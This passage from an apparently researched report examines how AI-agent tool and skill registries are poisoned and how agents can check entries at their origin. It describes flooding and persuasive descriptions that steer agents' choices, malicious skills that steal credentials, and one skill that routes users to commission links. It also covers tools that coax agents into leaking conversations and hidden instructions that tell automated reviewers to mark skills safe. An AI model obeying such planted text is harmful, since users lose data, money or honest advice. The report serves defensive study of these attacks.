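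The think tank Demos studied a different Russian source, a foundation under EU sanctions that presents itself as a human-rights group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31 per cent used the claims without citing their source, and 52 per cent refuted them.

GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's search results. The sites had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for only one after it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking never works, but removing bad pages doesn't supply the missing good ones, and other sites may repeat the same claim.

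Copies of a claim on other sites are a known problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to posts. The network's claims may then reach an agent through a site it has better reason to trust. DFRLab's later study, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much AI training data. Correcting the search index won't remove a claim that a model has learned in training.

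Nobody has directly measured how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. The estimate multiplies survey results, population sizes and Google search shares. One step counts only one visit a month for each person who uses chatbots for news. That step alone could make the estimate far too low, though other steps may inflate it.

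### Which registry results carry over

Flooding carries over best from tool catalogues to document collections and to subjects with few good sources. On a well-covered subject, an attacker would also have to outrank pages that have accumulated links for years, and none of these experiments tested that on a live search engine. The success of low-effort flooding in tool catalogues is therefore weak evidence that it would work in ordinary web search.

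The keyword triggers built for ClawHub skills are even less likely to work on a search engine whose ranking formula is secret and depends partly on links, because the attacker has much less to tune them against.

Wording still matters once an item is on the list, but how much depends on what else the agent can see. Honest rewriting changed product sales by a few points on average, far less than rewriting changed tool choices. But a single false page misled some search agents most of the time. An agent that reads several independent pages may notice a contradiction, a check that is usually unavailable when an agent picks a tool from its description.

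## What does a corrupted list cost the agent and its user?

An agent that can't tell good tools from bad by their descriptions can try them one by one, trust one or give up. Trying tools that don't work wastes tokens and time. Trusting one may leave the user with a worse or more expensive tool than an honest list would have offered. The chosen tool may also do harm later, for example by collecting private data.

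The harms from a corrupted list don't all increase together. A list of dead entries wastes the agent's effort, but the agent at least finds out that something is wrong. When the agent picks a working tool because of its persuasive description, it wastes no effort, so neither the agent nor the user has a reason to look for a better one.

### Checks before the first sound entry

Suppose a list has $n$ entries in random order, and $m$ of them are sound, meaning they do what the user needs. The agent checks entries one at a time until it finds a sound one, and one check is enough to tell whether an entry is sound.

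The sound entries divide the order into $m+1$ gaps: one before the first sound entry, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Each of the $n-m$ unsound entries is equally likely to fall into any gap, so on average $(n-m)/(m+1)$ of them come before the first sound entry. Adding the check that finds the sound entry gives

$$E=\frac{n-m}{m+1}+1=\frac{n+1}{m+1}$$

With ten entries, the agent needs 1.8 checks on average to find a sound one if five are sound, and 5.5 if only one is. If none is, it checks all ten and fails. The first bad entries therefore add little work. Replacing half of a sound list adds 0.8 of a check, while replacing four more entries adds another 3.7.

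Assuming a random order is also optimistic, because attackers try to put their entries at the top. If every unsound entry ranks above the sound ones and the agent works down the list, it needs $n-m+1$ checks to reach a sound entry. In a list of ten, that is six checks with five sound entries and ten with one. Limiting checks saves effort but causes more failures. Even in random order, an agent that stops after three checks has a 70 per cent chance of missing the only sound entry in a list of ten.

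Real checks also make mistakes. If a check wrongly passes one unsound entry in ten, an agent searching a list of ten with only one sound entry chooses that entry just 65 per cent of the time. Accepting an unsound entry also ends the search sooner, so a short search doesn't prove that the list was good.

### Tokens, calls and time

The table below estimates the tokens and time that checks take. It assumes that each description has about 250 tokens, roughly the length of 1,024 characters. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,024 characters as the maximum that OpenAI accepts. Each check takes one call and 15 seconds, and adds a skill file of 2,000 tokens, about the average length. The model reads the list before the first check. After each check, it rereads the list and every file opened so far, as it would if the agent kept earlier steps in its prompt.

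| Sound entries in ten | Checks, random order | Checks, sound entries last | Tokens read, random order | Time, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 7,000 | 15 s |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6 | 13,400 | 28 s |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9 | 33,700 | 55 s |
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 60,300 | 83 s |
| 0 | 10, then failure | 10, then failure | 137,500 | 150 s |

Token use rises faster than the number of checks because the model keeps rereading the rejected files. With one sound entry instead of ten, the agent makes 5.5 times as many checks but reads almost nine times as many tokens. The bill may rise less steeply than token use, since some providers charge less for text the model has recently read. Many real descriptions are much shorter than 250 tokens, but shorter descriptions would reduce the totals for the worst lists only modestly, because most of those tokens come from skill files.

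Retries multiply the wasted time and tokens. If an agent searches three times in different words and gets ten useless entries each time, it makes 30 checks over seven and a half minutes. It reads about 410,000 tokens if it clears its prompt between searches, or about 1.2 million if it keeps everything.

The more tools a job needs, the more likely the agent is to miss at least one on the first try. If one list in five has no sound entry, and the lists are independent, an agent that needs five tools finds all of them without a retry only about a third of the time.

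All these figures are estimates. None of the attack studies described so far measured how many extra tokens, calls or minutes deployed agents used because of corrupted lists.

### Bogus records in file-sharing networks

Older evidence comes from the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, where people searched an index for a song, picked a listed version and downloaded it from strangers' computers. Companies working for the copyright industry filled these indexes with bogus records. *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Naoumov and Ross, 2006) found that most of these records carried a random identifier that matched no file. A user who picked one saw a message such as "more sources needed" while the program searched for a file that didn't exist.

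The team measured ten popular songs on each of two networks in 2005. On FastTrack, the network behind Kazaa, 65 to 95 per cent of the advertised copies were decoys (bogus records or deliberately corrupted files) for eight of the ten songs. On Overnet, 50 to 90 per cent of the copies were bogus for eight of the songs, although the team could see only part of that index. Fewer than 7 per cent of FastTrack's apparent users supplied over 77 per cent of the copies. About 14 of these apparent users shared each internet address, much as in a Sybil attack.

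Counting copies understates the problem for someone searching, because FastTrack's program showed one line for each distinct version. For most of the targeted songs, about 70 to 90 per cent of the versions were bogus. By the formula above, a user picking at random from 100 lines would need about three tries if 70 per cent were bogus and about nine if 90 per cent were. Liang and colleagues write that a user might try tens of identifiers without success, but they measured the index rather than what users did.

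Picking versions with many copies would have helped users avoid the missing files, since a bogus version typically had only one or two copies. It would have helped much less with avoiding corrupted versions, which usually had dozens of copies, as clean ones did, partly because users downloaded and shared them without knowing they were corrupted.

Searching again didn't always help either. On Overnet, some attackers added their own computers to the index, and these returned new random identifiers for every query. The attackers could also crowd out unrelated songs that shared a word with the targeted title. In an agent registry, an intruder or a dishonest operator could also generate new entries for each query, but an outside publisher would have to submit them in advance.

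The attack took few resources because its operators didn't have to send anyone a file. One computer could deposit thousands of text records for each song, and every user who picked one lost time. Such pollution also wastes network resources, partly through unproductive download requests, according to *Winnowing* (Shin, Reeves and colleagues, 2009).

Bogus records can even harm people who never use the index. Naoumov and Ross's *Exploiting P2P Systems for DDoS Attacks* describes how poisoned records can direct a network's users to an outside computer, such as a web or mail server, and overload it with traffic. When Liang and colleagues advertised their own machines on Overnet, the responses brought down their university's network. Entries in an agent registry can also contain addresses, so a popular bogus entry could in principle send agents' calls to someone else's server.

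### Overloading the index itself

A large enough flood might stop an index from answering anyone. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) consider this risk for three protocols: A2A (Agent2Agent); ACP, which lets agents find each other through a central registry; and CORAL, which combines a coordinating server with blockchain payments.

The researchers argue that an attacker could submit thousands of invalid entries to an ACP registry, or repeat queries, until it has no capacity left for legitimate agents. ACP lets operators limit how fast a client sends requests but doesn't require them to. The researchers based this argument on earlier literature and the protocol's design and didn't test it, although one of the paper's summary tables labels the ACP results as empirical.

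Louck and colleagues tested a CORAL server by having a client open 20 sessions and 20 connections in each of 50 trials. The server neither refused nor slowed any of them. The researchers call this full resource exhaustion, but they report no outage or delay for other users. The client created working sessions, which use memory and processing power, rather than index entries. The test therefore found a missing limit but didn't show that a flood of entries could disable an index. The researchers took their figure of up to 90 per cent downtime for polluted registries from another paper.

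They rate the risk as not applicable to A2A because agents contact each other directly. That is true of the protocol, but directories of agent cards give callers a shared index, which an attacker could try to overload.

An outage may waste less of each agent's effort than a flood of useless entries, although it would affect every search and not only those on the targeted subjects. When a call fails, the agent knows immediately that it has no list, whereas it can need ten checks to rule out ten useless entries.

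### What steering takes from honest publishers

An attacker who gains calls through persuasive wording takes them from other publishers. In the ToolTweak tests, each of the five equivalent tools started with about 20 per cent of the calls. The next table shows the estimated average share left for each of the four rivals, assuming the agent always picked one of the five. The last two columns cover a defence in which a language model rewrites every description in neutral language before the agent chooses. In the final column, the attacker has practised against that defence.

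| Agent's model | Attack | Attack, neutral rewriting | Attack adapted to the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 4.6% | 12.9% | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 6.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12.3% | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.5% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 18.2% | 16.4% |

On DeepSeek, an honest publisher would lose more than three quarters of its calls even if its own tool did not change. Neutral rewriting restores some of those calls, but not reliably. Sneh and colleagues also measured how close the overall pattern of choices was to an even split. Rewriting brought it closer in 88 per cent of cases on DeepSeek, 60 per cent on Qwen and 42 per cent on Llama.

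Publishers that charge by use lose income when they lose calls. Sneh and colleagues, who didn't measure revenue, argue that some could lose money even when their products are just as good. The loss may also grow in a registry that ranks by popularity, because a tool that agents stop choosing gets fewer downloads and falls further down the list.

If the five tools are equivalent, the user loses little from the switch. Otherwise, the loss depends on how much worse or more expensive the promoted tool is. If it cost twice as much as each rival, DeepSeek's shift toward it would raise the average price per call by about 51 per cent, and Llama's by 12 per cent. The user might never notice, because every job would still get done.

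### Harm after the choice

A tool that gets the agent to choose it can also influence what the agent sends to it. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested tools whose descriptions make private information seem necessary for the job. Their simulated users had already installed the malicious tool alongside three to five benign ones.

The agent chose the malicious tool in 86 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of information the tool was designed to collect. Once chosen, the tool received the user's request almost word for word. In separate tests, it received much of the earlier conversation, or about two thirds of the names of the user's installed tools. Restricting the tool's access to files wouldn't prevent this, because the agent itself sends the information.

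A tool that is chosen doesn't automatically receive this data. When Jia and colleagues adapted ToolTweak to the same task, the agent chose its tools less often and passed them little of the user's request even when it did choose them. A publisher who games a ranking for business may therefore pose no threat to the user's data. The ContextLeak rates apply only once the tool is installed, so they don't measure how many users would install it.

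A changed description can also corrupt the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the file to open or the account to pay. The tool then runs as designed, but with the wrong file or recipient.

In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai and colleagues tested this on 109 tasks from three test sets. On average across six models, the agent used the attacker's value and the description escaped all five detectors in 93.8, 81.5 and 63.8 per cent of cases for the three sets. The first two percentages appear to rest on 16 and 18 tasks, so the gap between them means little. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the third set to users stating the correct value themselves.

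Stating the value may protect the user less than this suggests, because the detectors also caught more of the descriptions in that set. Without detectors, success for Qwen3.8-27B was 94 and 100 per cent on the first two sets and 88 per cent on the third, so even a user who names the right file can't assume that this agent will open it.

Wasted checks also increase the risk of harm if the agent checks tools by running them. If only one of ten entries is sound and the agent tries them in random order, it runs an average of 4.5 unsound tools before finding the sound one. If one in fifty unsound tools did harm when run, the agent would have about a 9 per cent chance of running at least one harmful tool first. Reading an entry's files before running anything would avoid some of that risk but use more tokens.

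## What has been seen in public registries?

Most of the experiments described so far ran on copied or simulated catalogues. Since January 2026, security companies have also examined live registries, mainly ClawHub and skills.sh, and found thousands of malicious skills. They were looking for malware, and most of them sell protection against it. Their reports therefore give much more detail about what the skills did after installation than about how people and agents found them.

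### ClawHavoc, February 2026

At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent for the analysis and checked every finding himself. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills were disguised as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On Windows this was a program that could record keystrokes, and on a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

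Some of the names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. Koi counted 29, including clawhubb and cllawhub, which could catch a user who mistyped the real name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake tool named clawhub, which the registry removed on 3 February. A variant named clawdhub1 was still available afterwards and had nearly 100 installs. A look-alike name is a simple way to promote a tool because it matches searches for the real tool, or misspellings of it, even if no one has tuned the description.

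Other names came in batches. Koi's list contains 32 skills named "solana-" followed by five random characters, 29 that begin "youtube-summarize-" and 26 that begin "auto-updater-". This looks a lot like flooding. If the files in a batch were nearly identical, they would rank next to each other, and a batch of 29 could fill a list of ten. The names also contain words that people search for, and the version of ClawHub's code that developers examined in March ranked such names higher.

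But Koi counted entries in the catalogue and doesn't report what searches returned, so it's unclear whether the batches pushed legitimate skills off any list. The attackers may only have wanted some copies to survive when moderators removed others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one publisher that put the same payload into most of its skills. Unit 42 calls this "registry saturation" and thinks the aim was to collect as many installs as possible before detection.

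The attackers needed few accounts. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reports 314 skills from a single ClawHub user, hightower6eu, all of which the malware-scanning service classes as malicious. One account could therefore have published most of what Koi found. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, with 677 from one of them. It reports that the attackers registered in late January, when anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

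These totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and they don't agree very well. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills published between 31 January and 2 February, all of which used a server address that also appears in Koi's report. VPN Central dates its total of 1,184 to 5 February, but Koi had found only 824 by 16 February. Koi's figures are safer to use because VPN Central's account is second-hand.

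Koi's update also shows that the malicious share of ClawHub's skills fell from about 12 per cent to 8 as the registry grew to more than 10,700 skills by 16 February. About 6 per cent of the roughly 7,800 skills added between the two counts were malicious.

### A product list that the publisher controlled

Unit 42 monitored ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry's scanners had not blocked. One of them, money-radar, affected what the agent recommended to its user, which makes it closer to steering than anything in ClawHavoc.

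The skill was presented as an adviser on brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The agent had to download a file from the publisher's server before answering any question. The file listed about 60 products in eight categories, each with a link that earned the publisher a commission. The skill instructed the agent always to use those links.

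In effect, the publisher ran a small discovery index for financial products and could change the list at any time without editing the skill on ClawHub. Users would see what looked like expert advice. Unit 42 doesn't report how many people used the skill or whether the listed products were worse than others, so the harm to users is unknown. Honest comparison sites also earn commissions, though they usually disclose them.

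Another of the five skills, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token at the lowest price, before the agents could. That is fraud carried out through agents, but it doesn't involve a candidate list.

### AIR's test skill, June 2026

The security company AIR tested which signs of trust would stop a bad skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval. The maintainers merged it after a few days. Because stars belong to the whole repository, the new skill immediately appeared to have 36,000 of them.

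AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill sent agents to a setup page on a domain AIR controlled, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to run a script. The script only sent the user's email address back to AIR. AIR counted the replies and says it reached about 26,000 agents.

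Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look unsafe. Even an exact number would be hard to interpret. People who saw an advertisement chose the skill themselves, so their installs don't measure how often an agent would have found it through search.

The better-supported finding is that a new entry can benefit from the reputation of an established collection. That counts as promotion wherever an index uses stars in its ranking or an agent reads them before choosing. The Hacker News doesn't mention any change in the skill's search rank. AIR also didn't alter the skill's record, because the skill's text and the address in it stayed the same while the page at that address changed.

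### Cloned skills on skills.sh, July and August 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. On 2 July, the account's owner copied the complete source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into an organisation with a similar name.

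| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, first appear on skills.sh; one shows 2,264 installs |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills, which reach eighth place on the 24-hour trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them |

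The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded a program that searched the computer for more than 100 kinds of credential file and sent what it found to the attacker. A user or moderator who read only the listing would have seen the original authors' honest description.

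By early August, the skills' displayed install counts totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know the number of victims. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, the individual counters repeatedly stood near 300,000, also about a sixth of the total. The simplest explanation is that people usually installed the six skills together, so each installation counted six times. If so, there were nearer 300,000 installations, and one person or automated system could account for many of them.

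Some of the installs may not have been genuine. The number is surprisingly high, at 2,264 for a three-day-old copy, and researchers have already shown that they could inflate ClawHub's download counter. But Zenity doesn't report any evidence of faked installs in this case.

This campaign used popularity to promote the skills, which reached more users through the trending list. The publisher then changed its own entries. The campaign also used persuasive wording, though at a later stage than in the experiments. The setup document called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned the agent against the genuine package. The agent had already chosen the skill by then, so the wording influenced where it got the software rather than which entry it picked from a list.

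### How common are malicious skills?

The broadest scan, by the antivirus company ESET, found the lowest rate of malicious skills. By May, ESET had analysed nearly 900,000 unique skills and classed just over 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Another 25,000 or so looked suspicious.

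At the other extreme, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted for scanning, of which 6,637 were malicious.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | about 8% |
| ESET, March | 60,000 | about 600 | 1% |
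| ESET, May | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted | 6,637 | 18.5% |

VirusTotal's rate is not an estimate for any registry, because people may be more likely to submit a skill that already worries them. ESET's figures are probably weak evidence of growth, because the number of malicious skills rose fivefold in two months while the number scanned rose fifteenfold.

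ESET's low rate deserves some weight because an antivirus company has no commercial reason to understate the problem, but the rate may still be too low. VirusTotal found twice as many malicious skills in a collection about one twenty-fifth the size, which suggests that the two companies defined "malicious" differently or that ESET missed some. Sixty-two per cent of the malicious skills VirusTotal found contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. One skill for looking up health statistics contained an instruction to always report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. A scanner built to recognise harmful programs could easily miss such a file.

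*Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in skill marketplaces, found a critical security issue in 13.4 per cent of skills, though such an issue can be a careless mistake rather than an attack. It also reports at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills that were still on ClawHub when the report was published. Late in 2026, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which doesn't give the number of skills examined.

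The overall rate of malicious skills is also a poor guide to how often an agent will see one, because the skills may be concentrated on certain subjects. The ClawHavoc skills focused on a few, including cryptocurrency, YouTube and software updates. A search for a Solana wallet tool could therefore have returned many of them, while a search for a recipe planner might have returned none. If malicious skills were spread evenly, about 3 per cent of ten-item lists would contain at least one at a rate of one in 300, and 72 per cent would at Koi's original rate.

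### Evidence of tuned text and planned floods

None of these reports describes a skill whose text someone had tuned against an embedding model, as the Maryland team did with its keyword triggers. They also don't describe a set of entries designed to cover a range of queries, as in ToolFlood, or a description repeatedly tested against competing ones and rewritten. The batches in ClawHavoc come closest, but their publisher repeated a few keywords and did not visibly try to anticipate different requests.

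The absence of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The companies examined what skills did, but don't report looking for unusual rankings or comparing search results over time. A count of malicious files would also leave out harmless tools promoted with tuned text and floods of harmless entries.

Simpler kinds of optimisation do happen on live registries, as Zhang's renamed skills and Silverfort's faked downloads showed on ClawHub. Silverfort's test is the best live demonstration of the whole process from ranking to choice, because an agent then picked the promoted skill. But it was a single test by a security company, not an attack on real users.

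Attackers also write text to influence language models, but most published examples target the model that reviews a skill or the agent that has already loaded it. VirusTotal found one skill containing instructions for automated reviewers to override their warnings and mark it as safe. Of the 6,637 malicious skills, 90 had instructions hidden from human readers: 56 after long runs of blank lines, 28 in comments that web pages don't display, and 6 in invisible characters. An honest-looking description, with no special wording, could get such a skill onto a candidate list and lead the agent to choose it.

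The reports establish that attackers use registries to reach agents, but not how often an agent searched for a skill and picked a malicious one from the candidate list by itself. VirusTotal noted in February that most users found skills by browsing ClawHub, and AIR recruited people through an advertisement.

### How the registries responded

ClawHub first relied on its users to report skills. Its operators added a reporting feature on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, which had offered its help in the post that exposed hightower6eu. VirusTotal would scan each published skill with a language model and other tools, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub would automatically approve harmless skills, label suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan every active skill daily.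 OpenClaw also hired Jamieson O'Reilly, who had earlier inflated the download count of his own test skill, as a security consultant.

The registry later added its own scanner, ClawScan, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would also analyse skills and document what each one does. The early skills disappeared or were labelled malicious, and Unit 42 published only five unblocked cases from its work between February and May, so screening may have removed most of the crude attacks. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it checked, so its five cases don't give a rate. Unit 42 is also not an independent check on Koi, because it is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's software among its own products.

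Some of the five skills got into the registry with very little effort. Two skills for users of TradingView, a site for market traders, copied the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc three months after Koi had described it, and one of them passed ClawHub's automated audit. Another skill, omnicogg, hid its command in a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

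The Hacker News reports that Trail of Bits, another security company, got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh about three weeks before AIR announced its own test. An attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes a scanner. Koi also found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi's own checking tool, Clawdex, is a skill too, so users have to tell it apart from the fake ones.

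Apart from the reporting feature, these measures concern what a skill contains, so they wouldn't stop a publisher from listing 29 harmless skills with nearly the same name. ClawHub changed its search code in March and had capped the effect of popularity by June, but the published accounts don't connect either change with these campaigns.

The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, much of that time on the trending list, before anyone reported them. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Detection was faster on PyPI, where the attacker behind the Paperclip clones also uploaded two malicious packages. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one. Copies of the skills may remain in other catalogues, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still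 have to delete the ones they installed.

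## What does checking an entry at its origin prove?

An origin check compares an item's index entry with what the publisher released, whereas a scanner looks for harmful content in a skill. A successful check shows which domain, repository or key the content came from and that nobody changed it along the way. It doesn't show whether the content is true or whether the entry deserved its place on the candidate list.

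### The procedure

1. Treat the index entry as a pointer. Take the publisher's name and the item's identifier from it, but don't act on its description or address yet.
2. Find the publisher's origin from a source other than the index, such as the user's settings or an earlier successful check.
3. Fetch the publisher's record from that origin over a connection that authenticates the server.
4. Compare the record with the index entry, either word for word or by digest, a short fingerprint of the content.
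5. If the publisher signs its records, check the signature with a key from the origin. If a public log lists the records, check that it includes this one.
6. Install or call exactly the version that passed.
7. Check again when the version, address or key changes, and at regular intervals in case the publisher has withdrawn the item.

The connection in step 3 normally uses HTTPS. To get a certificate for a domain, an operator must show a certificate authority that it controls the domain, for example by placing a random value on the domain's website or in its records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. The server then proves to each caller that it holds the certificate's private key. HTTPS therefore authenticates a domain name, and an attacker can get a valid certificate for any domain they own.

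### Digests and signatures

A digest is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing one character produces an unrelated digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so an agent that has the right digest can download the file from any server and still detect a change.

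A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits both the key and the file. The check is only as reliable as the agent's evidence that the public key belongs to the publisher.

*Agent Registry (AREG)* (Van Bussel, 2026) proposes a registry format in which each entry records where to fetch an agent's definition, and the registry keeps no copy. The entry also contains a signature and the address of the public key. To verify a definition, an agent fetches it and the key from those addresses, then checks the signature. An intruder who can rewrite the entry can replace both addresses and the signature with a matching set, and the check will still pass.

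The signature still protects against someone who changes the file on the publisher's server without the key. But van Bussel acknowledges that AREG has no way to verify a publisher's identity beyond the registry's own login. To protect itself against a corrupted index, the agent has to get the key, or the domain that publishes it, from somewhere other than that index.

### An altered record

Suppose a company already buys software from Larch, an invented firm, and its agent's settings list larch.example as Larch's domain. An intruder breaks into the index and changes the listed address of Larch's invoice reader from api.larch.example to larch-api.example, which the intruder owns. The intruder also replaces the entry's digest, signature and key address.

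| Check | Using only the altered entry | Using the record at larch.example |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS certificate | Passes, because the intruder owns larch-api.example | Passes |
| Address | Nothing to compare it with | Differs from the index |
| Digest | Matches the intruder's file | Doesn't match |
| Signature | Fits the intruder's key | Doesn't fit Larch's key |

The agent catches the change only if it starts from the domain in its settings. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack on the index, because the entry may be out of date. Model Context Protocol expects other catalogues to copy new entries from the MCP registry about once an hour, so a legitimate change of address could take that long to reach them. Either way, the agent can ignore the index's version and use the one at larch.example.

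An origin check proves less when the user searches by ability. A user who asks for "something that reads invoices" hasn't named a publisher, so the agent may learn of Larch's domain only from the index. It can then confirm that larch.example published the tool, but not that Larch is a firm the user would trust. The cloned Paperclip skills came from a GitHub organisation whose name resembled the real one, and a check against that organisation would have passed. To detect the clone, the agent would have needed to know where the real Paperclip project was.

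### Transparency logs

Suppose someone takes over Larch's website for an hour, publishes a false record and then restores the original. An agent that visits later sees nothing wrong. A transparency log is a public list of records. Its operator can add records but can't remove them without leaving evidence. If agents accept only logged records, the intruder has to add the false one to the log, where Larch can find it.

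The log's operator calculates a digest for each record, then combines the digests in pairs until one remains, called the root. For four records with digests $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

$$R=H\big(H(a,b),\,H(c,d)\big)$$

where $H$ calculates the digest of its two inputs together. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies $d$ and $H(a,b)$. The agent calculates $c$ from the record itself, combines it with the other two and compares the result with the root, which the operator has signed. This is an inclusion proof. A log of $n$ records needs at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ digests for each proof. For the 72,606 version records that Kraishan copied from the MCP registry, that would be 17 digests, or 544 bytes.

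A second kind of proof shows that a newer root extends an older one, so the operator can't change earlier entries undetected. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different users. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose publishing each root on a separate public ledger so that anyone can compare it with the root they were shown. They also warn that one company may run both the service that approves registrations and the log that records them. If someone compromised that company, the log would record forged registrations just as it records real ones.

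### How current designs establish the origin

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry runs some origin checks when a publisher submits an entry. For a name based on a domain, it requires the publisher to put a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then log in with the matching private key. To publish under a GitHub organisation's name, a person must now be an owner of the organisation, so an ordinary member can't overwrite its servers. For packaged servers, the registry also looks for the entry's name inside the package, which stops a publisher from claiming someone else's package.

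The MCP Registry does not make this check for remote servers. According to its documentation, the owner of example.com may list a server at any public address, and several publishers may list the same one. The name com.example/weather therefore shows an agent who published the listing, but not who runs the server. A publisher could list a respected company's server under the publisher's own name and description.

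The registry's checks can also fail. *MCP Registry*, a record in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes a problem in versions of the registry before 1.7.9. If the host of a container image refused the registry's request because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the entry. A publisher could then claim an image it didn't control. OSV rates the flaw as low severity, but it shows why an agent that can't complete its own check should treat the entry as unverified.

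An MCP entry also gives an agent little to compare, because it doesn't list the server's tools and its description is limited to 100 characters. Van Bussel cites a March 2026 roadmap that plans "Server Cards", which MCP servers would publish at a fixed address. Until there is a standard place for such a record, an agent may not know where on a publisher's domain to look.

In Agent Finder (2026), a draft specification, publishers list their tools and agents in a catalogue file at a fixed address on their own website, and registries build their indexes by crawling those files. An agent can then compare the index with the original file. Each identifier also contains a domain, as in urn:ai:acme.com:server:weather, but in the examples for individual developers that domain is github.com or hf.co, which belongs to the hosting platform. Signed identity information is optional.

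Agent Finder also asks publishers for two to five sample queries, which registries use to create embeddings for search. This should help agents find honest tools, but it also gives an attacker an approved place to put text that matches users' requests. An origin check would only confirm that the attacker wrote that text.

Agent Community's *Agent Identity & Discovery (AID)* (2026) puts the pointer to an agent in DNS. A client that knows a company's domain looks up a text record under the label _agent. The record gives the agent's address, its protocol and, optionally, a public key. If there is a key, the client sends the agent a random challenge. The agent signs it together with details of the request, and the client checks the signature with the key from DNS. Each signature expires within five minutes, and the client can't follow redirects during the test, so the server at the listed address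 has to answer.

The check proves that the server holds the key in the domain's record, but not that the server's operator agreed to represent that domain, since anyone can copy another company's address and public key into their own DNS record. The MCP registry doesn't prove such agreement for remote servers either. AID offers an extra test in which the server also signs the domain's name. Clients request this signature by default but reject answers without it only in the strict setting, so the default doesn't protect users against a false association.

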